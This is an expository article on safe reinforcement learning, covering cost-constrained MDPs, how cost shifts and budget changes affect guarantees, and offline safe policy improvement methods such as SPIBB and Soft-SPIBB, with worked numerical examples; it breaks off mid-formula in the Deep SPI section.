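# Safe policy improvement and cost constraints in reinforcement learning when safety costs change

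## Rewards, costs, budgets and the ways they can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions from the results of its own actions. Researchers have applied it to robotics, data-centre cooling, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models. Some of an agent's possible actions in these settings cause harm, and safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train and run agents under limits on that harm. Often, a new way of acting must be no worse than the one people already trust, and the harm it causes must stay under a set limit. Both requirements are harder to meet when the hazards, limits or surroundings change over time.

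At each step the agent observes its current state, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. Its *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a final step, and the *return* is the total reward over that run. For a delivery robot, an episode might be one morning's round, with a reward for each parcel delivered.

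Harm could go into the same number as a deduction, but then somebody has to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. It is often easier to say how many near-collisions per round are tolerable. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the underlying mathematics, suggests that most problems people care about are easiest to state with several objectives. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) does this by keeping harm in a separate account. Each action yields a reward $r$ and a *cost* $c$, and the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

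$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[c_1+c_2+\dots+c_T\big]\le d .$$

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost of step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $d$ is the *cost budget*. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over everything random, including the policy's own choices. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Many papers also discount later steps, so that costs far in the future count for less. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviewed seven ways of writing the constraint and placed this one among the most popular. Cost has the same mathematical form as reward here, so an algorithm can multiply cost by an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier, subtract the result from reward, and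 otherwise use ordinary methods.

### Two meanings of safety

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined the field as learning to earn a high return on tasks where the learner must also "ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". This definition includes two rather different requirements, and a method may meet one or both.

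One promise is about a *baseline policy*, the policy already in service. Safe policy improvement (SPI) means producing a new policy that, with a stated probability, performs at least as well as the baseline, up to a stated slack. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, give a condition which for a single reward reads

$$\Pr\big(J(\pi)-J(\pi_b) > -\zeta \,\big|\, \mathcal{D}\big) > 1-\delta .$$

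$J$ is the expected return, $\pi_b$ the baseline, $\zeta$ the slack, $\delta$ the risk of failure that the user accepts, and $\mathcal{D}$ a log of past episodes. Learning is *offline*, so the learner has only the data collected by the baseline and cannot try anything out before deployment. The formula therefore uses a probability to account for what the log leaves uncertain about the world.

In *online* learning, the agent learns while it acts, so any harm it does while learning is real. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies a typical version. Before each episode, the agent picks a policy using data from earlier episodes. It aims to keep regret (the reward lost relative to the best policy that meets the budget) growing slowly. In the stricter of the paper's two settings, every policy it picks must also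 stay within the budget, with high probability.

The budget promise doesn't refer to a baseline. Suppose the robot has two plans. Plan A goes through a crowded hall and earns 10 per episode at cost 8. Plan B goes round the back and earns 4 at cost 1. The budget is 3. If A is the baseline, switching to B meets the budget but loses 60% of the return. If B is the baseline, switching to A greatly improves the return but exceeds the budget by 5. So either promise can hold while the other fails. The extreme case is a robot that never leaves the depot. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) remarks that real applications commonly have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. Such a policy is a useful fallback, but it is not an acceptable replacement for a working baseline.

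Satija and colleagues treat each cost as a negative reward and require the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on every signal separately. The permitted cost therefore depends on the baseline's cost. With A as the baseline, the new policy may have a cost of 8, far above the budget. With B as the baseline, the limit is 1, which, slack aside, rules out any use of A, although the budget has room for some. They justify this approach by arguing that a CMDP needs its budget in advance, which they regard as its major limitation. García and Fernández also list the choice of the limit among the drawbacks of constrained methods. The objection is fair when nobody knows the right budget, but when an owner or regulator has already set one, the baseline's cost is a poor substitute for it. Satija and colleagues also sketch a way to certify an absolute limit from logged data. It takes the baseline's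 value, adds the estimated improvement, subtracts an error margin, and returns "no solution found" if the result falls short.

### What a budget on the average allows

If the robot must commit to a single plan, only B fits the budget, and the return is 4. It can do better by choosing A with probability $p$ at the start of each episode and B otherwise. The expected cost is then $8p + (1-p) = 1 + 7p$, which stays within the budget of 3 as long as $p$ is at most 2/7. The expected return is $4 + 6p$, so the best choice is $p = 2/7$, which gives an expected return of about 5.71.

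The gain from randomising is a general feature of CMDPs. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which using only deterministic policies can lose as much as the whole gap between the best and worst policies. But *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, with $K$ constraints on long-run average cost and under some conditions on how the states connect, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states. The blog post also notes that randomised policies are hard to defend where somebody must account for the outcome, as in autonomous driving.

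That worry is partly justified, because no episode in the example costs 3. Five in seven cost 1, and the rest, which use A, cost 8. If the cost of A rises to 15, the unchanged policy costs $15 \times 2/7 + 5/7 = 5$ on average. The new optimum uses A with probability 1/7 and earns an average reward of 4.86. For these policies, the table also reports the *violation rate*, which is the share of episodes over budget, and the *excess cost*, which is the mean amount by which episodes exceed the budget, counting compliant ones as zero.

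| Policy | Cost of an A episode | Expected return | Expected cost | Violation rate | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| A with probability 2/7 | 8 | 5.71 | 3 | 29% | 1.43 |
| A with probability 2/7, after the rise | 15 | 5.71 | 5 | 29% | 3.43 |
| A with probability 1/7, after the rise | 15 | 4.86 | 3 | 14% | 1.71 |

In the last row, the new optimum is back on budget and breaches it half as often as the original policy did. Its excess cost is still higher than before the rise, because each breach is now 12 over the limit, up from 5. A constraint on expected cost cannot capture this increase.

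This affects how to read published guarantees. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm runs has "zero constraint violation". At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly picks either a known safe policy or a more rewarding candidate and follows it to the end. The probability of picking the safe policy is the candidate's overshoot of the budget divided by the gap between the two policies' costs, using a cautious estimate of the candidate's unknown cost. For the two plans, this gives plan B a probability of $(8-3)/(8-1) = 5/7$, exactly the optimum above. The theorem is correct, but it concerns expected cost, and two episodes in seven would still cost 8, over the budget of 3.

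Averaging across a whole training run hides even more. A learner that follows "always A" for two episodes and "always B" for five has a mean cost of 3, so a measure that lets low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones shows no violation. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) points out that earlier algorithms, which alternate between adjusting the policy and the penalty weight on cost, had guarantees only for the average policy and might be fully unsafe in, for example, half of the episodes. *Positive constraint violation* prevents this offsetting by adding up only the overshoots, here 5 in each of two episodes, for a total of 10.

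Even so, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* computes the overshoot from each policy's expected cost. By that definition, a learner that tosses the 2/7 coin before each of the seven episodes has zero violation, though its total realised cost would be much the same. It is therefore worth checking whether each paper sums expected or realised costs.

### Limits on each episode and on each step

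A stricter constraint requires an episode's total cost to stay within the budget with probability one. In the two-plan case, only plan B meets this constraint, which lowers the expected return by 1.71.

A hard limit does not always reduce the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem with two actions. Going left brings one unit of reward and one of damage and can be repeated, while going right ends the episode. If average damage is limited to $c$, the best policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. For $c = 5$ that probability is 5/6, and about a third of episodes suffer more than 5 units of damage. Under a hard limit of 5, the best policy goes left exactly five times and then right. Both policies earn 5 units of reward on average. The hard limit does not reduce the average here because the agent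 can stop partway, whereas the robot commits to a plan at the outset.

A policy needs memory to earn more reward while respecting the hard limit. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot keep a count up to five, and the only such policy that respects the limit always goes right and earns the least. Castellano and colleagues show that adding the remaining budget to the state provides enough memory.

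A limit on probability falls between a limit on average cost and one that must hold with certainty. It might require, for instance, that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state in an episode be at most $\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to enforce this with an ordinary expected-cost constraint. For steps numbered 0 to $T$, each unsafe state has a cost of $1-\delta/(T+1)$, each safe state has a cost of $-\delta/(T+1)$, and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$, so the chance of entering an unsafe state is also at most $\delta$. However, a policy can meet the probability limit and still violate the expected-cost constraint. If a policy enters the unsafe region in one episode out of a hundred and spends 50 steps there, its expected number of unsafe steps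 is 0.5, so it violates the constraint at $\delta = 0.05$ even though its chance of entering an unsafe state is only 0.01.

Finally, the limit can apply to each step. If plan A incurs its cost one unit at a time over eight steps, it satisfies a limit of 1 per step, but its total is still 8. If the limit is 0.5 per step and plan B incurs its single unit in one step, B fails even though its total is well within the budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions, which is the case that matters if one action can be fatal. A per-step limit can itself apply to an average, as in the stepwise constraints of Li and colleagues, which bound the expected cost at a given step.

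### Four kinds of cost shift

A *cost shift* is any change in what incurs cost, how much it costs, or how much cost is allowed. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes such changes through a context that varies over time and may alter the dynamics, the rewards, the costs or the validity of the constraints. The agent may observe parts of this context and have to infer the rest. Recent data remain a fair guide to the next episode when the change is smooth, but become misleading when it is abrupt. An adversarial change follows no pattern, so a guarantee has to hold for the worst possible sequence of changes.

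**The cost function changes.** The same action in the same state now has a different cost, as when plan A's cost went from 8 to 15, perhaps because the hall had become a hospital ward. The change can be abrupt, as when a new rule takes effect, or smooth, as when repair prices rise slowly. Theorists also study costs that an adversary chooses. Unless somebody announces the new costs, the agent learns them only by incurring them. In the two-plan case, it observes A's cost only in episodes that use A, so an agent that had stopped using A would never discover that its cost had fallen again.

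**The budget changes.** The change is usually abrupt, and the agent usually observes it, because a person sets the number. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, want an agent that acts more cautiously when the user lowers the budget and more boldly when the user raises it. Wachi and colleagues mention a speed limit that changes during a drive, which is a budget on the cost of each step. A budget can also tighten smoothly on a schedule. An adversarial sequence of budgets is less of a threat if the agent sees each value before it acts.

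Cutting the robot's budget from 3 to 2 makes $p = 1/7$ optimal, with a return of 4.86, just as raising A's cost to 15 did. But when the budget changes, the agent can know at once that it must change its mixture of plans. If the budget falls below 1, no mixture of the two plans complies.

**The task or hazard layout is new.** The rule "touching an obstacle costs 1" stays the same, but the obstacles are in different places. Formally, this is also a change in which states carry cost. In practice it differs because the whole layout changes at once, and the old one is little help. Moeini and colleagues test agents on goal and obstacle positions outside the range of their training. The change is abrupt and initially hidden, and the layout then stays fixed for the rest of the test. The agent adapts through its growing interaction history, without updating its weights (in-context reinforcement learning).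 Their constraint applies to the expected cost of every test episode, including the earliest, when the agent has the least history to use. Layouts can also drift slowly or be rearranged by an opponent.

**The dynamics change, so that the same actions cost more.** A wet floor lengthens the robot's braking distance. Each near-collision still costs 1, but plan A now leads to fifteen of them instead of eight. The average costs are the same as in the earlier example, where the cost of each near-collision rose, but here even a perfectly accurate table of costs would not help, because the robot's predictions of where its actions lead are wrong. Such changes may be smooth (worn tyres), abrupt (rain) or adversarial (people who deliberately block the robot's way), and they are often hidden. In Tomashevskiy's driving experiments, the context consists of traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers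 and sensor noise. The detector reads this context directly from the simulator, which a real car could not do.

Tomashevskiy distinguishes two ways a shift leads to failure. A policy may keep satisfying a constraint that no longer describes what is dangerous, or the right constraint may be available but the agent has too little time to adapt to it. A better detector helps with an obsolete constraint, but it helps with slow adaptation only if it detects the shift early enough.

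The promise to do no worse than the baseline can also fail when the environment changes. If the log was recorded before the floor got wet, a policy that beats the baseline on that log may do worse than the baseline on the wet floor. Satija and colleagues list changing environments among the problems outside the scope of their method.

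## Improving on a baseline policy from logged data

Suppose the delivery robot has followed one policy for a year and its owner has kept the log. An engineer wants to replace that policy with a better one, and must show from the log alone that the replacement meets the SPI guarantee. If the slack $\zeta$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the owner accepts a 5% risk that the new policy earns over half a parcel less per round than the baseline. A program that always returns the baseline satisfies the guarantee for any $\zeta$ and $\delta$, so a useful method must also find improvements reasonably often, with a slack small enough to make the guarantee meaningful.

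The offline literature has two main families of methods. The first generates a new policy and then tests it statistically. The second restricts the search so that the new policy can differ from the baseline only where the log has enough data.

### Testing a candidate before deployment

The testing approach comes from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The user chooses a minimum acceptable performance $\rho_-$ and a risk $\delta$. The algorithm sets aside four fifths of the logged episodes as a test set and uses the remaining fifth to choose a single candidate, the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass the test. It then computes a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with confidence $1-\delta$, using only the test set. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns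 "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in use.

The split prevents the chance of error from growing with the number of policies considered. Each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability up to $\delta$, so testing two policies on the same data and keeping whichever passes can fail with probability up to $2\delta$, and a real search goes through thousands of policies. With the split, the search can compare any number of policies on the training data, because only the one it selects is evaluated on the test data.

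The harder step is to estimate the return of a policy that has never run. Thomas and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which reweights each logged episode by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions. For an episode $\tau_i$ with return $R(\tau_i)$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weighted return is

$$X_i = R(\tau_i)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

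The average of the $X_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected return, as long as the baseline sometimes takes every action the candidate would take, but it can be extremely noisy. Suppose the baseline tosses a fair coin between two actions at each of ten steps, and the candidate always takes the first. Episodes in which the baseline took the first action at all ten steps get a weight of 1,024, and all others get zero. A log of 900 episodes has about a 42% chance of containing no episodes with nonzero weight. The problem gets worse quickly as episodes get longer.

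To get a lower bound from such data, the algorithm clips each $X_i$ at a ceiling $c$, giving $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. Clipping can only lower the average, so the bound stays valid. With $n$ test episodes and $\hat\sigma^2$ for the sample variance of the $Y_i$, the bound is

$$\bar Y-\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} .$$

A higher ceiling $c$ keeps more of the information in the large weights but increases the last term of the bound. For 700 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, that term is 0.012 when $c=1$ and 0.12 when $c=10$, with returns scaled so that the best possible return is 1. The algorithm chooses $c$ using 5% of the test data and computes the bound from the rest.

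This bound needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which makes it conservative. Thomas and colleagues also tried Student's $t$-test, which treats the sample mean as normally distributed, and a bootstrap, which estimates the spread by resampling the data. They call these versions "semi-safe" because each relies on a false but reasonable assumption.

In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the fully safe version found an improvement with 900 logged episodes. Cross-validation during the candidate search reduced that to 400. A repeated version of the procedure, using the bootstrap, found improvements with as few as 50. The repeated version never wrongly accepted a policy in a small gridworld or in a test on advertising decisions that used real data from a Fortune 20 company. In Mountain Car, it wrongly accepted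 a policy in under 0.6% of cases, below the allowed 5%.

Repeated rounds of improvement can raise the risk of accepting at least one bad policy more than the original paper stated. The paper gave an upper bound of $2\delta$ on this risk over $k$ rounds, but the correct bound is $k\delta$, as Thomas (2017) acknowledged in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything about the whole sequence, although each round keeps its own 5% limit. An owner who plans weekly updates for a year and wants 95% confidence that none of them introduces a bad policy would need a $\delta$ of about 0.001 per update.

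A smaller problem is that the test represents the baseline by a single number, the threshold $\rho_-$, which in the experiments was an estimate of the initial policy's return. If that estimate is too low, a candidate can correctly pass the test and still be worse than the baseline.

Thomas and other colleagues later generalised the arrangement into the *Seldonian framework*, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user writes down a function $g$ that is positive when a policy has an undesirable property, together with the probability $\delta$ with which the user will tolerate that outcome. If $\pi_{\mathcal D}$ is the policy an algorithm returns from the log $\mathcal D$, the algorithm must satisfy

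$$\Pr\big(g(\pi_{\mathcal D})\le 0\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

High-confidence policy improvement is the case $g(\pi)=\rho_- - J(\pi)$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return. The robot's owner could instead set $g$ to the expected number of near-collisions minus three. Satija and colleagues, including Thomas, apply the framework to several reward and cost signals at once. The framework's main attraction is that the user has to know which outcome is unacceptable but doesn't need to know how the algorithm works. The 2015 paper already required the guarantee to hold however anyone tunes the algorithm's other settings.

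### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Importance sampling discards much of the information in long episodes because it treats each episode as a single sample. An alternative is to use the individual steps in the log to estimate a model $\widehat M$ of the environment, and then find the best policy in that model. The estimates are the average reward after each action in each state and the frequency of each next state. But the model also reproduces chance results in the log. If the baseline took some action only twice in a year and was lucky both times, the model will overestimate the action's value, and the optimiser will choose a policy that relies on it.

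*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) presents SPIBB, an algorithm that requires the new policy to give an action the same probability as the baseline wherever the log contains fewer than $N_\wedge$ visits to that state-action pair. The remaining probability in each state goes to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. The algorithm alternates between updating the policy this way and re-estimating the values until the policy stops changing.

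Take one state with three actions and a threshold of $N_\wedge=20$.

| Action | Visits in log | Baseline probability | Estimated value | Greedy policy | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 5.0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The greedy policy always takes action 3, whose estimated value is based on only three samples. SPIBB keeps the probability of action 3 at 0.2 and moves the other 0.8 to action 2. If the estimates for actions 1 and 2 are about right, this raises the value of the state by $0.8\times1.4-(0.5\times1.0+0.3\times1.4)=0.2$. The true value of action 3 does not affect this gain, because SPIBB and the baseline take that action equally often. If action 3 is actually worth −2, the baseline gets 0.52, SPIBB gets 0.72, and the greedy policy gets −2.

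(The counts are odd for a log that the baseline produced itself, which ought to contain action 3 about 29 times in 143 visits. Suppose an older policy recorded most of it. The rule works in the same way, but the theorem below assumes that the baseline collected the log.)

Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule that lets the new policy take a poorly sampled action less often than the baseline, but never more often. In the state above, both rules give the same policy. If the estimate for action 3 were 0.5, the looser rule would drop the action altogether, while the strict rule would keep its probability at 0.2. The looser rule mostly did better in their experiments, but it has no proof of safety.

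### How many visits the theorem requires

For the strict rule, the theorem states that the new policy is a safe improvement with probability $1-\delta$ and slack

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N_\wedge}}-\Delta,\qquad L=\ln\frac{2^{S+1}SA}{\delta}.$$

This formula follows the paper's appendix; in the main text, the logarithm is mistakenly outside the square root. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the return, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions. The logarithm $L$ comes from requiring the estimates to be accurate for every well-sampled pair at once. It contains $2^{S+1}$, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. $\Delta$ is the new policy's return in the estimated model $\widehat M$ minus the baseline's, so a large predicted gain offsets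 some of the possible error.

The paper's gridworld has 25 states, 4 actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and returns between 0 and 1. At $\delta=0.05$ the logarithm is 25.6, and with $N_\wedge=20$, one of the values in the experiments, the first term is 128. Returns can differ by at most 1, so a guarantee that the new policy is at most 128 worse is empty. Reducing the first term to 0.1 would require a threshold of about 33 million visits for each state-action pair. Halving the term to 0.05 would quadruple that threshold.

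Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, did a similar calculation for Wet Chicken, a benchmark with 25 states and 5 actions in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall and starts again if it goes over. They print a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair for a slack of 8, but that figure corresponds to $\delta=0.95$. The formula gives about 2.07 million at the $\delta=0.05$ they specify. Their baseline scored 29.5, so the slack permits a fall to 21.5, while a policy that acts at random scores 20.7. Two million visits per pair would therefore guarantee little more than that the new policy beats a random one. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees for this reason.

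In practice, people set $N_\wedge$ by trial and error. The theorem explains why copying the baseline limits the damage, but the evidence that SPIBB is safe at a threshold of 10 or 20 comes from experiments.

### The original experiments

That evidence is quite good. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs per setting, trained a policy on each, and reported mean performance over all runs and over the worst 1%. The worst-1% mean matters more here because an owner usually gets only one log.

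In the gridworld, the agent moves in the chosen direction 75% of the time and earns 1 for reaching the far corner. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even from very large logs, because some actions were still rare in them. A robust method, which optimised for the worst environment consistent with the data, did even worse. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and did not head for the goal. A third method, RaMDP, subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions. Its mean score was excellent with a penalty weight of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary offline learning, and at 0.004 it also began to avoid the goal. Even at the best setting, its worst runs on small logs fell below the baseline. The looser SPIBB rule always stayed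 above the baseline, and the strict one dipped slightly below it only with a low threshold and logs of ten episodes.

The ranking did not change much when a uniformly random policy collected the data, which breaks the theorem's assumption about the data-collecting policy. SPIBB still performed best, although it was not fully safe with thresholds of 10 or less and at most 20 episodes of data.

A second set of experiments used randomly generated environments with 50 states and varied the quality of the baseline. When the baseline was poor, ordinary learning and RaMDP were both better and safer than SPIBB on small logs, since almost any change helped and copying the baseline slowed learning. When the baseline was already close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs. They could still lose about half the distance between the baseline and the optimum,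 which is 5% of the gap between random and optimal play if the baseline had closed 90% of that gap. SPIBB is therefore most useful when the existing policy is already good and a worse one would do serious harm.

Visit counts don't work when states are continuous and no state recurs. For a simulated helicopter, the team replaced counts with a measure of how many logged states lay nearby, and trained a neural network under the same rule. With logs of 10,000 to 30,000 steps, ordinary deep Q-learning performed well below the baseline. The SPIBB version beat the baseline's mean at thresholds of 1 or more, and its worst 10% of runs also improved at thresholds of 8 or more. The theorem covers only finite environments, so it does not apply to this version.

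### The soft variant and its repair

A hard threshold treats 19 visits as ignorance and 20 as knowledge. Soft-SPIBB, which Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes introduced in 2019, instead lets the policy change anywhere, by an amount that depends on the uncertainty. In every state $s$ the new policy must satisfy

$$\sum_{a} e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\ \le\ \epsilon ,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is an error estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits, and $\epsilon$ is the total allowance. In the three-action state, take $e$ to be simply one over that square root and $\epsilon=0.1$. The best use of the allowance is to move about 0.15 of probability from action 1 to action 3, giving 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35. Action 3 is expensive to change, but its estimated value is so high that it is still worth it. Unlike the hard rule, the soft one does bet something on the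 three samples, and the size of the possible loss depends on whether $\epsilon$ is small enough.

Nadjahi and colleagues offered a proof that this was safe, but Scholl and colleagues found that it relied on an assumption that fails in very simple environments. The proof assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast along a path, so the expected error at the next step must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the error at the current one. For example, a state might have a single action that leads to one of two final states with equal probability. If the log contains 100 visits to the first state, each final state has about 50, so the error there is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The assumption allows a factor of only 1.05 when $\gamma=0.95$, and this example violates it for any discount factor above 0.71. In the random environments from the earlier experiments, Scholl and colleagues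 also found no baseline and log for which the assumption held everywhere once the discount factor exceeded 0.6.

Their repair adds a second constraint. In every state, the new policy must look at least as good as the baseline according to $\widehat Q$, the average return that actually followed each action in the log:

$$\sum_a \widehat Q(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\ \ge\ \sum_a \widehat Q(s,a)\,\pi_b(a\mid s).$$

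The difference in value between the new policy and the baseline depends on the baseline's true action values, multiplied by the changes in action probabilities and summed over the states the new policy visits. Each true value is an estimate plus an error, so the sum has an estimated part and an error part. The new constraint makes the estimated part non-negative, and the soft limit keeps the error part small. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value from any starting state is therefore at most $\epsilon G_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ below the baseline's, where $G_{\max}$ is the largest possible return of a single run.

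The proof requires independent returns for each state-action pair. Separate episodes can easily meet this requirement if each contributes at most one return per pair. In one long run, returns that start a few steps apart share most of their rewards, so they are not independent. Scholl and colleagues tested the bound on Wet Chicken, a task that consists of one long run.

In the 25-square river problem, setting $\epsilon=0.01$ gives a slack of 8 and a guaranteed score of 21.5, compared with the baseline's 29.5. With 5,000 logged steps, the mean over the worst 1% of runs was 29.6, almost the same as the baseline. With a million steps it rose to 32.1, or 35.4 with an error estimate that accounts for the variance of the returns. The best possible score is 43.1. The bound held in every run, by so much that it is probably far too loose. A meaningful guarantee and a clear improvement are therefore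 possible together, but only with a million steps of data, even for a problem this small.

In a separate comparison, Scholl and colleagues tuned each algorithm for performance alone. Methods that penalise uncertain actions performed better on average, while methods that restrict the policy had better worst cases, especially on small logs. The best of the restrictive methods was another version of Soft-SPIBB, which limits increases in an action's probability but not decreases and has no proven guarantee. The tuned settings for all the Soft-SPIBB algorithms included $\delta=1$, a nominal confidence of zero, so even the repaired algorithm had no useful guarantee in this comparison.

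All these methods need the baseline's action probabilities, which are sometimes unknown, for example when the log records doctors' decisions. In 2020, Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes estimated the baseline from the log and extended the SPIBB guarantee to the estimate. The obvious estimate, the frequency of each action in each state, works only if one policy produced the log. In the three-action state, the frequencies are 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, which describe the older policy that recorded the data, not the one now in service.

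### Getting more from the same log

If the theorem requires too many visits, one option is to use each visit to estimate more than one state-action pair. SPIBB estimates every pair separately, but often several are known to behave alike. For example, a floor may be equally slippery in every corridor, or a motor may fail at the same rate whatever the robot is carrying. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) uses this kind of knowledge. The user supplies a model that gives each transition probability as a formula, such as $p$ for slipping and $1-p$ for not slipping, without having to know $p$. The algorithm then pools the visits of state-action pairs that have the same set of formulas. If a hundred pairs share one slip probability and the log has three visits to each, the pool holds 300 visits, enough to pass a threshold of 200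 that no pair would reach alone.

Their other method removes actions before looking at any data. For each state, it computes the return the agent can guarantee even under the worst chance outcomes. If an action's best possible return is lower than that, no optimal policy would take it. In one of their examples, the guaranteed return from a state is 0, while the best possible return after a certain action is below −180, so the method removes that action. This reasoning depends on which transitions are possible and on their rewards, but not on their probabilities, so the removal remains valid if the probabilities later change. This is unusual among the results in this literature.

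Engelen and colleagues tested both methods on five benchmarks with 1,024 random seeds each. Pooling cut the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude in a gridworld and in a biased game of rock-paper-scissors. Pruning cut it by up to two orders of magnitude in Pac-Man and Taxi but found nothing to remove in the other three environments. Both methods applied only in Taxi, where combining them gave the largest gain. More thorough pruning with an automated theorem prover was impractical because one prover took six hours to decide a single state-action pair and another had not finished after twelve.

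The paper states that pooling is guaranteed to perform at least as well as standard SPIBB. This is true of the number of state-action pairs the algorithm is free to improve, but not of every policy it produces. In Taxi, rock-paper-scissors and a resource-gathering task, the worst runs fell below the baseline, and they fell further with pooling than without it because one wrong estimate affected many states. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 suppressed this effect in rock-paper-scissors. All the losses were within the slack the guarantee allows, but in Taxi that slack was about 2,895, which is too large to offer much assurance. With pooling, the guarantee also depends on the user's model being correct. If one corridor is more slippery than the rest, the pooled estimate will be wrong there however large the log.

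Engelen and colleagues cite a bound that also lowers the number of visits the theorem requires, by replacing the exponential factor inside the logarithm with a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. For Wet Chicken, the threshold falls from about 2.07 million visits to 1.18 million, if we correct their printed formula by squaring the slack. The reduction is much larger when there are many states, but the threshold still depends on the slack and horizon.

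### From logs to online deep learning

Counting methods, however refined, don't help an agent that sees the world through a camera, because it never sees exactly the same image twice. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends safe policy improvement to online learning with neural networks. The baseline is now the agent's own current policy, which the agent updates after each batch of new experience. The aim is for no update to make the policy much worse.

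The agent jointly learns an encoder that compresses each image into a short description, a *world model* that predicts rewards and next descriptions, and a policy that chooses actions from the descriptions. The world model may be badly wrong about situations the current policy rarely reaches, so a policy that looks good in the model may lead the agent into them. The encoder may also give the same description to two situations whose difference doesn't matter under the current policy but matters a great deal under the next one.

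A small maze illustrates the second problem. Two corridors end in similar-looking cells. Moving right is fine in both, but moving up earns a large reward in one and a severe penalty in the other. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes in action probabilities, learned to represent the two cells identically. The best it could then do was always move right, for a return of about 4.8. *DeepSPI*, the new algorithm, represented the cells differently and reached a return of about 8.

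The theory limits how far one update can go. For every state and action, the ratio of the new probability to the old must stay between $2-C$ and $C$, for a constant $C$ slightly above 1. Let $M^*$ be the true environment, $\overline M$ the world model, and $J(\pi,M)$ the expected return of $\pi$ in $M$. Let $D$ be the largest ratio in the update, $L_R$ and $L_P$ the world model's average errors in predicting rewards and transitions under the current policy, and AEL the average episode length. The improvement theorem then states that

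$$J(\pi,M^*)-J(\pi_b,M^*)\ \ge\ J(\pi,\overline M)-J(\pi_b,\overline M)-\zeta,$$

$$\zeta=\mathrm{AEL}(\pi_b)\Big(\frac{L_R}{\gamma}+K_V L_P\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma}+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

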